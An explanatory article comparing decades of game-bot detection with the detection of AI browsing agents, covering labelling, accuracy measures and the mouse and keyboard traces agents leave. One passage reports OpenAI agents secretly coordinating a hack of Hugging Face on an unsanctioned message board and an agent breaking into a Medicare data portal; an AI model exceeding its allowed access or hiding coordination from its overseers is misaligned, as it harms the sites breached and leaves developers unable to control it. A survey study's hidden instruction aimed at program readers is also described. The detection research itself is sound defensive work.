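# What game bot detection teaches about identifying AI agents online

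## Game bots, web bots and AI agents that browse

A game bot is a program that plays an online game in place of a person. Such programs are nearly as old as online games. In the 1980s and 1990s, players of text-based multiplayer worlds used scripts to map rooms and gather resources, according to *The history of bots in games* by Denuvo, a company that sells anti-cheat software. Game companies have tried to find and remove bots for more than twenty years.

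Websites now have a similar problem with browsing agents. A browsing agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that operates a real web browser to carry out a task such as booking a flight, using the same pages that people use. Many automated programs don't try to look human, and sites can catch many of those with little effort. For both games and websites, it is harder to find signals that still work when a program imitates people well. A signal here is any measurable property that differs between people and programs, such as the rhythm of key presses.

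### Gold farming and aimbots

Large bot operations exist mainly to make money. In World of Warcraft, a role-playing game that had 11.5 million subscribers in 2008, players earn gold, the game's currency, by killing monsters and collecting what they leave behind. This takes hours of repetitive play, so some players prefer to buy gold with real money. *Battle of Botcraft* (Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues, 2009), a study of bots in the game, gives the July 2009 price as $11.70 for 1,000 gold. A subscription cost up to $15 a month, so selling about 1,300 gold a month was enough to cover it. A program can collect gold around the clock, and one operator can run many accounts. Operators of bots for Ultima Online, an earlier role-playing game, were already building small server farms for this purpose.

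The bot can be quite simple. The operator gives it a list of map coordinates and the levels of monster to fight. The program then walks the character from point to point, attacks monsters of those levels, picks up the loot and starts again. Glider, a popular World of Warcraft bot of the period, worked this way. To walk somewhere, such a bot needs only its own coordinates and the target's. If its position stops changing, something is in the way, and the program backs up a few steps, turns and tries again.

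Much of the harm falls on other players. In the small economy of a game like this, a flood of farmed gold raises prices for everyone who earns gold by hand. Blizzard, which makes World of Warcraft, claimed in a lawsuit that bots added more than $1 million a year to its operating costs. That figure is Blizzard's own, but bots probably did raise its costs.

An aimbot, a different kind of cheat, aims for a human player in a shooting game while the player still decides where to go and whom to fight. Early aimbots for Quake and Counter-Strike locked onto opponents. A gold-farming bot produces hours of play with nobody at the keyboard, so evidence builds up over time. With an aimbot, a person is present, and the program may act for only a fraction of a second at a time. A test that checks only whether a human is present will pass nearly every aimbot user.

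### The arms race in games

Most early bot programmers wrote their own game clients. A client is the program on the player's computer that displays the game and exchanges messages with the company's servers, and a home-made one can send those messages without anyone playing. Game companies responded by updating their games often, which broke the home-made clients. Programmers had to repair them after every update, and the repairs became harder as the official clients grew more complex.

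Those updates pushed programmers towards bots that drive the official client. Such a bot sends mouse and keyboard events to the game, reads certain pixels from the screen and sometimes reads the game's memory. Denuvo describes a fishing bot that watched for a change of colour at the float and then clicked. Because the official client handled all contact with the server, a game update did much less damage to these bots, and operators could adjust a short script when an update moved something.

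Companies then began to scan players' computers for known bot programs, and some games used CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Gianvecchio and colleagues judged scanning ineffective, and it had also drawn complaints about privacy. They thought CAPTCHAs inadequate because a player could solve one and then hand the session to a bot, while repeated tests would interrupt the game more than players would tolerate. They proposed observing mouse and keyboard input in the background instead, because they expected a bot's input to be more regular and less varied than a person's. They also expected determined developers to respond with bots that modelled human behaviour, and hoped only to make such bots expensive to build.

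Bots with learned behaviour have since appeared. Denuvo reports that between 2021 and 2023 many bot sellers advertised machine learning and computer vision as standard features, and that scripts for competitive games such as League of Legends had come to imitate human play. Advertisements are weak evidence of what a product can do, and Denuvo does not attribute the change to behavioural detection in particular. Cheaper machine learning would probably have reached bot makers anyway. Still, the sequence fits what Gianvecchio and colleagues predicted. A bot in the official client does not send the malformed messages that defenders had relied on to detect bots. If its movements also come from a model of human play, regular timing becomes a less dependable clue.

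### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent has a language model at its centre, together with a set of tools that the model can call and standing instructions on how to use them. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, a study of seven such agents, describe a loop that repeats until the task is finished:

1. The agent's software passes the current state of the page to the model.
2. The model chooses an action and outputs it as a tool call, for example to click a button or type a city into a box.
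3. The software executes the call through browser-control software. This may be an automation framework such as Playwright, or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface through which another program can operate the browser.

The page then changes and the loop repeats. All seven agents in the study completed a flight booking, a shopping task and a forum post, usually within three minutes, although one took up to ten minutes to book the flight.

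Agent designs differ mainly in the first step, which is taking in the page. A page-reading agent works from the Document Object Model, the browser's internal outline of the page, in which a button appears as a labelled element in a tree. A screenshot-reading agent gets an annotated picture of the page. Hybrid designs use both. The division resembles the older one between game bots that read memory and those that read pixels. Similarly, a page-reading agent can take in text that never appears on the screen, while a screenshot reader is limited to what the browser draws.

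The comparison with game bots weakens at the second step. Glider followed coordinates that its operator had chosen. A browsing agent receives a goal in words and can work out how to reach it on a page that its makers never saw, so there may be no fixed route for a defender to recognise. The third step is closer to what game bots did, because the tools that click and type are ordinary code, which tends to do the same thing in the same way each time. Any mechanical regularity in a browsing agent therefore seems most likely to appear there.

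Some agents run in their maker's data centre. Others run on the user's machine, either as an extension to a normal browser or as a browser with the agent built in. Agents on the user's machine visit websites through the user's home connection, and the user may be sitting in front of the screen.

### How much traffic comes from agents

Published figures on bot traffic vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Many web bots are crawlers, programs that only fetch pages. AI companies run crawlers to collect training data, build search indexes and look things up when a user asks a question. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) separates these from agents that fill in forms and make purchases. Among the company's customers in December 2025, training crawlers produced 74% of AI-driven traffic and scrapers that fetch fresh information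 produced another 24%. Agents produced 1.7%, although their traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year from a very small base.

Headlines about bots overtaking people are therefore weak evidence of how much traffic comes from agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear for the network company Cloudflare, says that "agent traffic" has passed half of all internet traffic, but its figure covers every kind of bot. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that Cloudflare's public tracker put bots at 57.6% of web requests around June 2026.

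The best recent estimate for agents alone is much smaller. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over thirty days ending in late November 2026 and classed 0.2% of them as agents acting for a person. Another 44% were other bots. Without those, about 1 visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer's bot share is lower than Cloudflare's largely because Packer counted only browsers that run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, whereas Cloudflare counts every request for a page, including those from simpler programs. The sample is a few dozen customers of a new detection service, many of whom presumably signed up because they had a bot problem. The low estimate is somewhat more credible because the company sells agent detection and would benefit from a higher one.

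Agent traffic is growing fast from a small base. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* that agent requests on the security company DataDome's network rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion. The mix of agents also changes so quickly that a study only months old can omit the largest source of traffic. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests HUMAN Security counted in October, and that Meta's personal agent Muse alone sent 59%. Muse was not among the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

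Most of this activity is shopping research. In the October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages. HUMAN Security found that only 2.3% of agent activity in 2025 was on checkout pages, while Packer cites a Microsoft study in which 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of all activity and the second is a share of sessions. A session that loads thirty product pages and one checkout page counts as reaching a checkout, even though almost all of its activity is on product pages.

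### Why a site wants to know

Abuse is the most familiar reason for websites to detect bots. Automated visitors try stolen passwords, test stolen payment cards and copy whole catalogues. For HUMAN Security's typical customer, nearly one visit in five in 2025 was a scraping attempt. A game company can ban almost any program that plays for a person, but a shop often wants an agent's business. After detecting a program, the shop still has to work out whether it is a customer's assistant or part of a fraud operation, since either may compare products rapidly and then pay.

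Billing also depends on identification. Cloudflare lets publishers charge AI companies for each page crawled, but it cannot charge a crawler it fails to recognise. Identification also matters for fair access when stock or server capacity is limited, because automated buyers can empty a ticket sale and heavy crawling can slow a site for the people using it. Data quality is affected too, since a publisher who counts agents as readers will misjudge the audience, and a researcher running an online survey needs to know that people answered it.

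The last reason is to trace agents that cause harm. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The agency responsible for the portal learned of the breach only in September, from an email that OpenAI sent to its public inbox (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Detecting that the visitor was a program would have been of limited use to the agency without some way to tell whose program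 it was. Few agents currently offer one. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026.

### How to measure a detector

Most detectors score each account or session and flag those above a threshold. Suppose a site has already removed the cruder bots and has 30,000 visitors left, of whom 100 are agents (Packer's 1 in 300). The detector's performance figures below are invented.

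| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People | 299 | 29,601 | 29,900 |
| Total | 389 | 29,611 | 30,000 |

The detection rate is the share of automated sessions that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human sessions that it flags, here 299 out of 29,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are automated, here 90 out of 389, or 23%. So a detector can score well on the first two measures even when about three of every four sessions it flags are human.

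Precision depends heavily on how common agents are. If half of the 30,000 visitors were agents, the same detector would flag 13,500 agents and 150 people, for a precision of 99%. Researchers usually choose the mix of agents and people they test on. Wang and colleagues, for instance, collected 1,000 trials from each of seven agents and 546 from people, so agent trials outnumbered human trials by more than twelve to one. Detection and false positive rates from such a test can carry over to a live site if the agents and people there behave like those in the study, but precision has to be recalculated for the site's own traffic.

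AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector scores a random bot above a random human, with ties counted as half. If three bots score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two people score 0.5 and 0.2, the bot has the higher score in five of the six possible bot-human pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too many people for any site to use. Two detectors with the same AUC can therefore catch quite different shares of bots at a false positive rate of 1%.

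All four measures also depend on which programs were tested. Gianvecchio and colleagues limited their analysis to the game bots of 2009, and Wang and colleagues caution that future agents may behave more like people. A 99% detection rate against programs that do not try to imitate people does not measure how well the same detector would work against programs that do.

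## Deciding what counts as a bot and labelling examples

Calculating detection rate, false positive rate, precision or AUC requires labels showing which accounts or sessions are automated. Researchers call labels they trust to be correct "ground truth". Someone has to define "bot" before labelling can begin, and a game company, a shop and a survey researcher may reasonably choose different definitions.

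### What the detector should look for

Automation doesn't always break a game's rules, even though it is the obvious target for a detector. *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2013) studies Yul-Hyul-Gang-Ho Online, a Korean role-playing game that sells its players a bot, an item called the Box of Black Soul. A perfect detector of automation would flag every customer who used the item, and the publisher would have no reason to act.

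*You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016) reports that gold-farming groups mostly run bots, but some hire low-paid workers to play by hand. These workers would pass any test for being human. On one server of Aion, another Korean role-playing game, the groups detected in the study had an average of 83 bot characters and a maximum of 590, and the richest group held game money worth about $107,000. A company that wants to stop this trade has to look for one operator behind many accounts, whether people or bots are playing them.

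Harm is probably what most companies care about in the end, but a session record doesn't show it directly. In practice they label something that tends to go with it. Lee and colleagues, for example, concentrated on gold-farming groups and left aside individuals who use bots, because the groups do more damage. The choice of target changes the label in quite ordinary cases:

| Case | Automated? | Breaks the rules? | One operator, many accounts? |
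|---|---|---|---|
| A player uses the bot that the game sells | Yes | No | No |
| A worker plays by hand for a gold-farming group | No | Depends on the game | Yes |
| A player runs a bot overnight in a game that bans bots | Partly | Yes | No |
| A customer sends an agent to buy a train ticket | Yes | Depends on the site | No |
| A survey participant has an agent answer the questions | Yes | Usually | Not necessarily |

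The train ticket example comes from Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026). *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* argues that the usual definition of a bot doesn't account for agents like this one, which a site may want to admit while it blocks other bots. Leaving agents out of the labels can also cause errors. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), a neural network trained on two labels, human and bot, classed 39.1% of AI agent sessions as human.

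### Sessions that are partly human

Some sessions have no single correct label. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe the problem for studies that pay people to answer questions or take part in experiments online. They distinguish three ways in which large language models (LLMs) affect the results:

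- Partial LLM Mediation: the participant uses a model for some of the work, such as translating the instructions or improving the wording of an answer.
- Full LLM Delegation: an agent reads the study, clicks through the consent form and answers the questions, with little or no human involvement.
- LLM Spillover: people behave differently because they expect models to be present, even when none is. Someone who suspects that the other player in an experiment is a model might cooperate less, for instance.

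Rilla and colleagues place the first two on a continuum with no clear cutoff. Many agents can also hand the browser back to their user when they encounter a CAPTCHA, so one session may contain both human and automated actions. Spillover involves no automation, but it complicates labelling because the human examples can change over time.

The same categories work fairly well for a shop. A customer who asks a chatbot which kettle to buy and then orders it by hand is a case of partial mediation. The mouse and keyboard input is human, and the shop has little reason to object. A customer who sends an agent to place the order has delegated the whole task, but the customer and the payment are real. An undeclared agent that copies the shop's catalogue for a competitor is also automated. The label "unwanted" may fit only the copying agent, but the shop can rarely tell an agent's purpose from a record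 of its clicks.

Game players mixed their own play with a bot's long before language models existed. Lee and colleagues describe people who play for several hours and then switch on a bot to farm for a few more. Such players could escape their detector because it summarised a whole week of activity and used a high threshold. Summarising shorter periods would help, but only if the labeller knows when the bot was running.

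A study by Rilla and colleagues suggests that automatic checks are too unreliable to be treated as ground truth in doubtful cases. They hid an instruction in the page that people could not see but a program reading the text could, and 16 participants (1.6%) followed it. A background bot check gave low scores to 2.7% of participants. Only 2 of the 16 were in that group, so the two checks would have labelled almost entirely different participants as automated. Several other participants passed every check and then gave identical, nonsensical answers.

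### Ban lists

A game company's easiest source of labels is its list of banned accounts. *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) used such a list from NCSoft, the company behind Aion. The data covered 88 days in 2010 and 49,739 characters that had played for more than three hours. NCSoft had labelled 7,702 of these characters as bots, and its staff had checked each ban.

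The researchers calculated 114 features of each character from the game's logs. Some described the character's own play, such as hours online, items harvested and how often it sat down to recover health. Others described its dealings with other players, including time spent in parties (groups that fight together), the variety of its social contact and its position in the networks of trade and mail. Many of the differences between bots and people were large. About 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items a day, while a person could hardly manage 1,000. Most bots stayed in parties for over four hours on average, while most people left within two hours and twenty minutes.

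Kang and colleagues kept the 62 most informative features and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested it by tenfold cross-validation, splitting the characters into ten groups, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until they had tested on every group. The model's classifications matched NCSoft's labels for 96.06% of characters.

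That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every character human would have scored 84.5%. The model detected 74% of the banned characters, and it flagged only about 0.5% of the characters that were not on the list.

The bigger problem is that a ban list records only who was caught. NCSoft gave accounts penalty points for abnormal activity and blocked them once the total was high enough, so a bot with few points was labelled human in the data. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the penalty system, including its mistakes, and scores better on the test for doing so. If the model finds a bot that NCSoft missed, the result is counted as an error. Lee and colleagues mention that business decisions also influenced bans in their own deployment.

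Kang and colleagues concede that the ban list is incomplete, and they interpret their model's errors with that in mind. They think the unbanned characters that the model flagged were probably bots that NCSoft had not yet blocked, because they behaved like banned bots. The banned characters that it missed behaved like ordinary players, so Kang and colleagues think they were probably people who used a bot occasionally. Both explanations are plausible, but the resemblance is weak evidence for them. The model flags characters whose features resemble those of banned bots, so the flagged characters would look like bots even if they were all people. A week-by-week check of the flagged characters found some bots, which is better evidence, but Kang and colleagues do not say how many.

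### Invisible observers

Lee and colleagues got their labels from game masters, the staff who police a game from inside it. A game master's character can teleport to any player and watch while invisible. The procedure had four parts:

1. At least two game masters watched a randomly selected character at the same time, and each judged independently whether it was a bot.
2. The researchers kept the character only if all the judgements agreed.
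3. The game masters gave reasons for their judgements, and the researchers put these into a standard form.
4. To find slips, the researchers trained a model on every labelled character except one and had it predict the one left out, repeating this for each character in turn. A prediction that contradicted the label pointed to a possible mistake.

The labels, produced between December 2013 and March 2015, cover 650 bots and 549 humans in the games Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul. A detector that measures repetition in a player's activity reached an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99 on data from these characters.

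Lee and colleagues report a kappa of 1.0 for the observers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and its maximum is 1.0. The researchers had already discarded every character the observers disagreed on, so the result had to be 1.0. They don't report how many characters they discarded, which would be more useful to know.

The discarded characters were presumably the hard cases, such as a person who repeats the same hunt for hours or a bot with unusually varied behaviour. Dropping them gives cleaner training data, but it also makes the test easier than the live game. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector is right about 98% of clear cases and 60% of unclear ones, and that one character in five is unclear. Its accuracy would be 98% in a test on unanimous cases but about 90% in the game. Unanimous observers can also be wrong, since they will all label a part-time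 bot user "human" if they watch while that person is playing by hand.

The check for slips can also bias the evaluation. When researchers reconsider only the labels that differ from a model's predictions, any correction brings the labels closer to those predictions, so a similar model will score better against them. In the Aion data, observers had labelled only 150 characters, so the researchers reused players' logs from several periods to get 346 examples. Cross-validation could then put the same player in both the training and the test data, which may partly explain why Aion had the highest AUC of the three games.

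I would be wrong to treat these as fatal flaws.

The inspectors' labels are still better than a ban list, because the inspectors watched the play and judged it without relying on the old penalty system. Lee and colleagues found that inspectors did not have to be highly skilled once the procedure was in place, which lowers the cost of new labels after a game update.

Chung and colleagues obtained far more examples with less work. The Box of Black Soul was an official item, so they needed no observers to label players, and they collected examples of 10,282 bot players and 20,543 human players from one server in one month. But players have no reason to disguise a permitted bot, so these examples are a poor guide to bots that try to hide.

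### Controlled websites

Websites have no game masters, and an agent's visit may last only three minutes, so an observer has little to watch. Researchers have instead built sites that record only invited visitors. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues (2024) gave each of 20 sellers of web traffic a different address for a copy of the same site. The addresses differed only in a random string, and the researchers recorded only requests containing one of these strings. In three months of 2023 they collected 507,080 requests and could trace every one to its seller. Wang and colleagues adapted the method for browsing agents and human volunteers, putting a ten-character random string in each visitor's address.

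The address proves who received it, but not what operated the browser. The traffic sellers advertised their visitors as real, so labelling those visitors as bots depended partly on other evidence, such as supposed iPhones with screen sizes that no iPhone has. In the study by Wang and colleagues, students did the tasks on their own computers, so a student who secretly used an agent would have counted as human, though nothing suggests that any did. The risk is greater with paid strangers. Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to.

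The main drawback of controlled sites is their narrow coverage of the web. Wang and colleagues used 56 undergraduates from one university, three set tasks and, for the agents that run on a user's machine, three computers. When they tested their classifier on a task missing from its training data, using behaviour alone, its F1 score fell by as much as 0.369. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. Adding browser fingerprints, the technical properties by which a site can recognise a browser and device, limited the fall to 0.068. The combination would probably work less well elsewhere, because the new task ran on the same few machines, which the fingerprints largely reflected.

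Fayolle and colleagues had even fewer human examples. They made 40 visits themselves from two Linux laptops, compared with 1,079 visits by agents, and their classifier correctly identified the visitor as a human or a specific tool 99.3% of the time. They sensibly ran some of the agents on the same two laptops, so the classifier could not use the hardware to tell those agents from people. But 40 visits are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 7% of human visits would still make no mistakes on 40 independent visits about one time in twenty, and repeated visits by the same researchers are not independent.

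Choudhary and colleagues combined data from different sources instead of recruiting people. Their human examples came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, and their agent examples came from Anthropic's model Claude doing ten other web tasks, such as filling in a form. They generated the bot examples from assumed statistical distributions, because real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to obtain. Their three-label detector identified every agent. They attribute this to traces left by the browser-control software, which is plausible, but the detector may also have picked up on the difference between solving puzzles and doing other tasks. Recording people on the same ten tasks as the agents would show how much that difference contributed to the result.

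### Checking the labels behind an accuracy figure

Research on Twitter bots shows that such differences can greatly inflate a score. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) reports that very simple decision rules came close to the best published results on standard datasets, apparently because the rules relied on traces of how researchers had sampled and labelled the accounts. Simple rules could even separate bots of the same type that came from different datasets. Collecting more data in the same way would therefore probably not help much.

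For any published accuracy figure, it is worth asking:

1. What does the label mean? "Automated", "banned" and "came from a traffic seller" are different properties, and a good score on one may not carry over to another.
2. Who assigned the labels, and did an earlier detector influence them? If it did, the score partly measures agreement with that detector.
3. How many examples did the researchers discard? If they dropped disputed cases without giving a count, the score is probably too high for live use.
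4. Did people and programs do the same tasks on similar devices? If not, the detector may have learned to recognise the task or the device.
5. How many different people took part, and did any appear in both the training and the test data? Thousands of sessions from a few dozen people are weak evidence about everyone else.
6. What would a trivial detector score? Useful comparisons are one that always answers "human" and one that asks only two or three yes-or-no questions.
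7. Did the programs have any reason to hide? Permitted bots and agents with default settings usually have none.

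## Reading mouse and keyboard input

Every key press, click and pointer movement reaches the game client or web page as a timestamped event. A minute of these events may be enough to decide whether a human produced them, whereas the detectors for Aion used a week or more of game logs. The cause of an odd pattern is harder to identify. It may be the software that sends the clicks, the absence of a human hand, or how the player or agent chooses what to do next, and better AI affects these three quite differently.

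### Glider and thirty human players

Gianvecchio and colleagues recorded 30 people playing World of Warcraft for a total of 55 hours, and ran the Glider bot for 40 hours with ten configurations in seven parts of the game world. Their program checked the keyboard and mouse about 64 times a second. Most of the players were students, 27 played in the laboratory, and 23 used characters below level 10, so the sample may not represent people who have played one character for years.

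The researchers grouped the raw events into actions:

- A keystroke is the press and release of one key.
- A point is a run of cursor movements with no button pressed and no gap longer than 0.4 seconds.
- A click is the press and release of a mouse button while the cursor moves no more than 10 pixels. If the cursor moves further, the action is a drag-and-drop.
- A point-and-click is a point followed by a click within 0.4 seconds.
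- A pause is 0.4 seconds or more without any action.

Glider and the players differed on nearly everything the researchers measured:

| Measure | Glider | People |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses less than 0.1 seconds after the previous one | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| Keystrokes shorter than 0.12 seconds | 36.9% | 3.9% |
| Mouse movements in a perfectly straight line | 81.7% | 14.1% |
| Drag-and-drops finished within 0.3 seconds | 100% | 56.6% |

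Some of the patterns probably came directly from Glider's code. The bot pressed keys 1 second or 5.5 seconds apart far more often than at slightly shorter or longer intervals, which suggests that a timer made it check the character's position and correct its course. It moved the mouse at a few fixed speeds for any given distance and often returned the cursor to its exact starting pixel.

The players' movements reflected the anatomy of the hand. They moved the mouse faster diagonally than horizontally or vertically, slightly faster to the left than to the right, and never above a certain speed. Glider's speed had no clear relation to direction.

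### Thirty-six actions and a vote

The detector describes each action with seven numbers: its duration, the distance the cursor travelled, the straight-line distance from start to end, the ratio of those two distances, the speed, the direction, and the key or button used. An eighth input marks the type of action. A neural network, trained to output 0 for people and 1 for bots, scores four consecutive actions at a time. A score above 0.75 counts as a vote for "bot". After nine scores, or 36 actions, the detector goes with the majority. An action took 1.10 seconds on average, excluding idle periods of more than ten seconds, so a decision took about 40 seconds.

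Using nine votes instead of a single score, at the same threshold, raised the share of the bot's input detected from 92.6% to 99.8% and reduced the share of the players' input wrongly flagged from 1.5% to zero. Each test used a bot configuration or a group of three players that the network had not trained on, so it could not succeed just by recognising individuals.

The false positive rate of zero is a little optimistic, because Gianvecchio and colleagues chose nine votes as the smallest number that produced no false positives on these same players. With eleven votes, about one human decision in a thousand was wrong. If errors were independent, nine scores, each with a 1.5% chance of being wrong, would produce a wrong majority only about once in ten million decisions. The real errors probably come in runs, since someone who plays like a bot for five seconds is likely to keep doing so. These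 rates are also per decision, and an active player generates about 75 eleven-vote decisions an hour. At one error in a thousand, the detector would wrongly flag someone about once every 13 hours of play. Thirty players are too few to establish how low the true rate is.

The network worked fairly well on a different game, Diablo 2, without retraining. Diablo 2 has a different view and controls, and MMBot, a free bot for it, does not read the game's memory. The network detected 86.4% of MMBot's input and flagged none of five people who played for ten hours. The researchers adjusted the threshold to get the best result on this data, so a company without labelled examples of a new bot would probably do somewhat worse. Still, the result is good evidence that the network had learned something more general than Glider's timers.

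### The cost of imitation

Gianvecchio and colleagues gave several reasons why bot makers would find it hard to imitate people. A bot could not replay a recording of human play, because the monsters and other players would be in different places. Generating input statistically would take more than 40 models, one for each combination of six action types and seven measurements. Because the models would be separate, they would miss the relations between measurements. The generated mouse movements would also have to carry out a task, and software of the time could produce movements with some human characteristics only if they were random.

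The estimate of 40 models is the most outdated of these points. A single generative network can now learn from recordings how speed, direction and timing vary together, and Choudhary and colleagues used one to produce cursor paths for an agent's tasks. The argument against replay is also weaker for web pages, which change less from moment to moment than a game world full of other players. Bots in 2009 avoided reading the screen because image analysis took too much computing power, but an agent that works from screenshots analyzes an image at every step.

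Other parts of the argument have held up better. A bot's input still has to look human while accomplishing the bot's task, and a detector that combines many measurements is harder to fool than one that checks a single timing pattern. A game company can also refuse to serve any client that doesn't send a record of its input.

### Seven browsing agents

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to browsing agents in May 2026. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, Meta's Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. They calculated 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement for each session by an agent or one of the 56 students.

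Mouse movement separated all seven agents from the students. An agent's pointer produced a single movement event where it clicked, followed immediately by the button press and release. Students moved the pointer to the target through a continuous stream of positions, with measurable curves.

The agents entered text in several different ways, none of which resembled human typing:

| Agent | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average key hold |
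|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted it with a keyboard shortcut | – | 66.6 ms |
| Atlas and Comet | Pasted it without typing | – | – |
| Claude for Chrome | Set the contents of the box directly | – | – |
| Manus | Typed it | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed it | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | Typed up to 20 characters and inserted the rest at once | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |

The students typed much more slowly and with far more variation, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last. ChatGPT Agent also sometimes used the Windows shortcut for pasting even though its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

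Two of the agents are open source, so Wang and colleagues could compare their code with the recorded input. Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keys, close to the measured 9.5. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded a gap of 5.3 milliseconds and a hold of 10.2. They think the browser queued the events and then processed them in bursts. If so, the recorded timing depends partly on the browser and might change on a slower computer.

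Corrections were weak evidence of a human typist, because Manus and Skyvern pressed delete at about the same rate as the students. Manus seemed to be clearing a box before filling it, while Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one, perhaps because its model had generated several versions.

The way the agents scrolled reflected how they read a page. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to the element they needed, which suggests they had found it in the page's internal outline. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled down in short jumps, as a program would if it had to look at each screenful. Browser Use did both.

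A classifier using these behavioural features assigned trials to one of the seven agents or to a person with an F1 of 0.999, compared with 0.82 for browser fingerprints alone. The researchers split the data by trial, so most students probably had sessions in both the training and test sets. F1 fell sharply on an unseen task, but mistaking Atlas for Comet lowers the score just as mistaking Atlas for a student does, so the classifier's ability to tell agents from people may have fallen less than the score suggests.

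Speed is more of a problem. The behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes, about as long as most of the agents took to finish a task. Adding browser fingerprints shortened the improvement period to about one minute.

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot controls. The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which had probably identified itself, since it appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare blocked some requests from the companies' own servers for Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, but all three agents finished their tasks. The result is useful to anyone relying on the free controls, but it is not a fair comparison of the two methods. The classifier had trained on these seven agents on the same site, and the test excluded Cloudflare's paid products.

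### Agents that type and move the pointer

Other versions of the same agents behave differently. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agents with 30 people on seven test pages. (They are not the Kang and Jeong who studied Aion.) Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed character by character, with roughly 40 to 70 key presses in a session, and on one kind of page their pointers covered more than 150 pixels between clicks. The key presses clearly differ from pasting, but distance alone doesn't show whether a pointer slid or jumped. The difference in behavior probably lies in the control software, because these versions were built to operate a computer from screenshots, whereas Wang and colleagues had tested Claude as a browser extension.

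Skyvern changed in the other direction. It typed short texts key by key in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but Kang and colleagues recorded almost no key presses from it, even when it submitted text. The two groups may have used different versions or settings, but a rule written for one set of results would have failed on the other.

Kang and colleagues report 100% accuracy from behaviour alone, using 108 features and 30 sessions for each agent and 30 for the people. The result is less impressive because the features included which pages a visitor had opened. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern each skipped the last test in all 30 runs, while the people completed it. A rule that checked only for the last page could have separated those four agents from the people without data on typing or mouse movement. The researchers attribute the skipping to agents that plan their whole route in advance.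 If they are right, part of the classifier's success came from the agents' decisions, which might differ on another site.

### Detectors that have never seen an agent

A detector trained on older bots can miss agents even when their input is plainly mechanical. Choudhary and colleagues trained four types of model to separate people from simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions of Claude operating the Chrome browser through Playwright. The neural network classified 39.1% of these sessions as human, a transformer 34.5%, and a random forest 30.0%. The fourth model, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, flagged every session as a bot. When the researchers added agents as a third class, the three types of model they tested identified every agent in all ten runs.

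Choudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to having only two labels, neither of which fits agents. But adding the third class also put agent sessions into the training data for the first time, and that may have made the difference. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-class detector would also flag agents if it were trained with them labelled as bots. A site that blocks all automation could keep two classes, provided its training data includes agents. A third class is useful to a shop that wants to admit agents but block scrapers.

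To find out how much information the detector needed, the researchers tried all 9,401 combinations of up to five features from a set of 17. Two features were enough to detect every agent. One such pair was the number of mouse-movement events per second and the variation in click duration. Another was the same event rate and the share of clicks that followed a sudden pointer jump. That share was zero in all the agent sessions because the software sent clicks without recording any pointer movement on the way.

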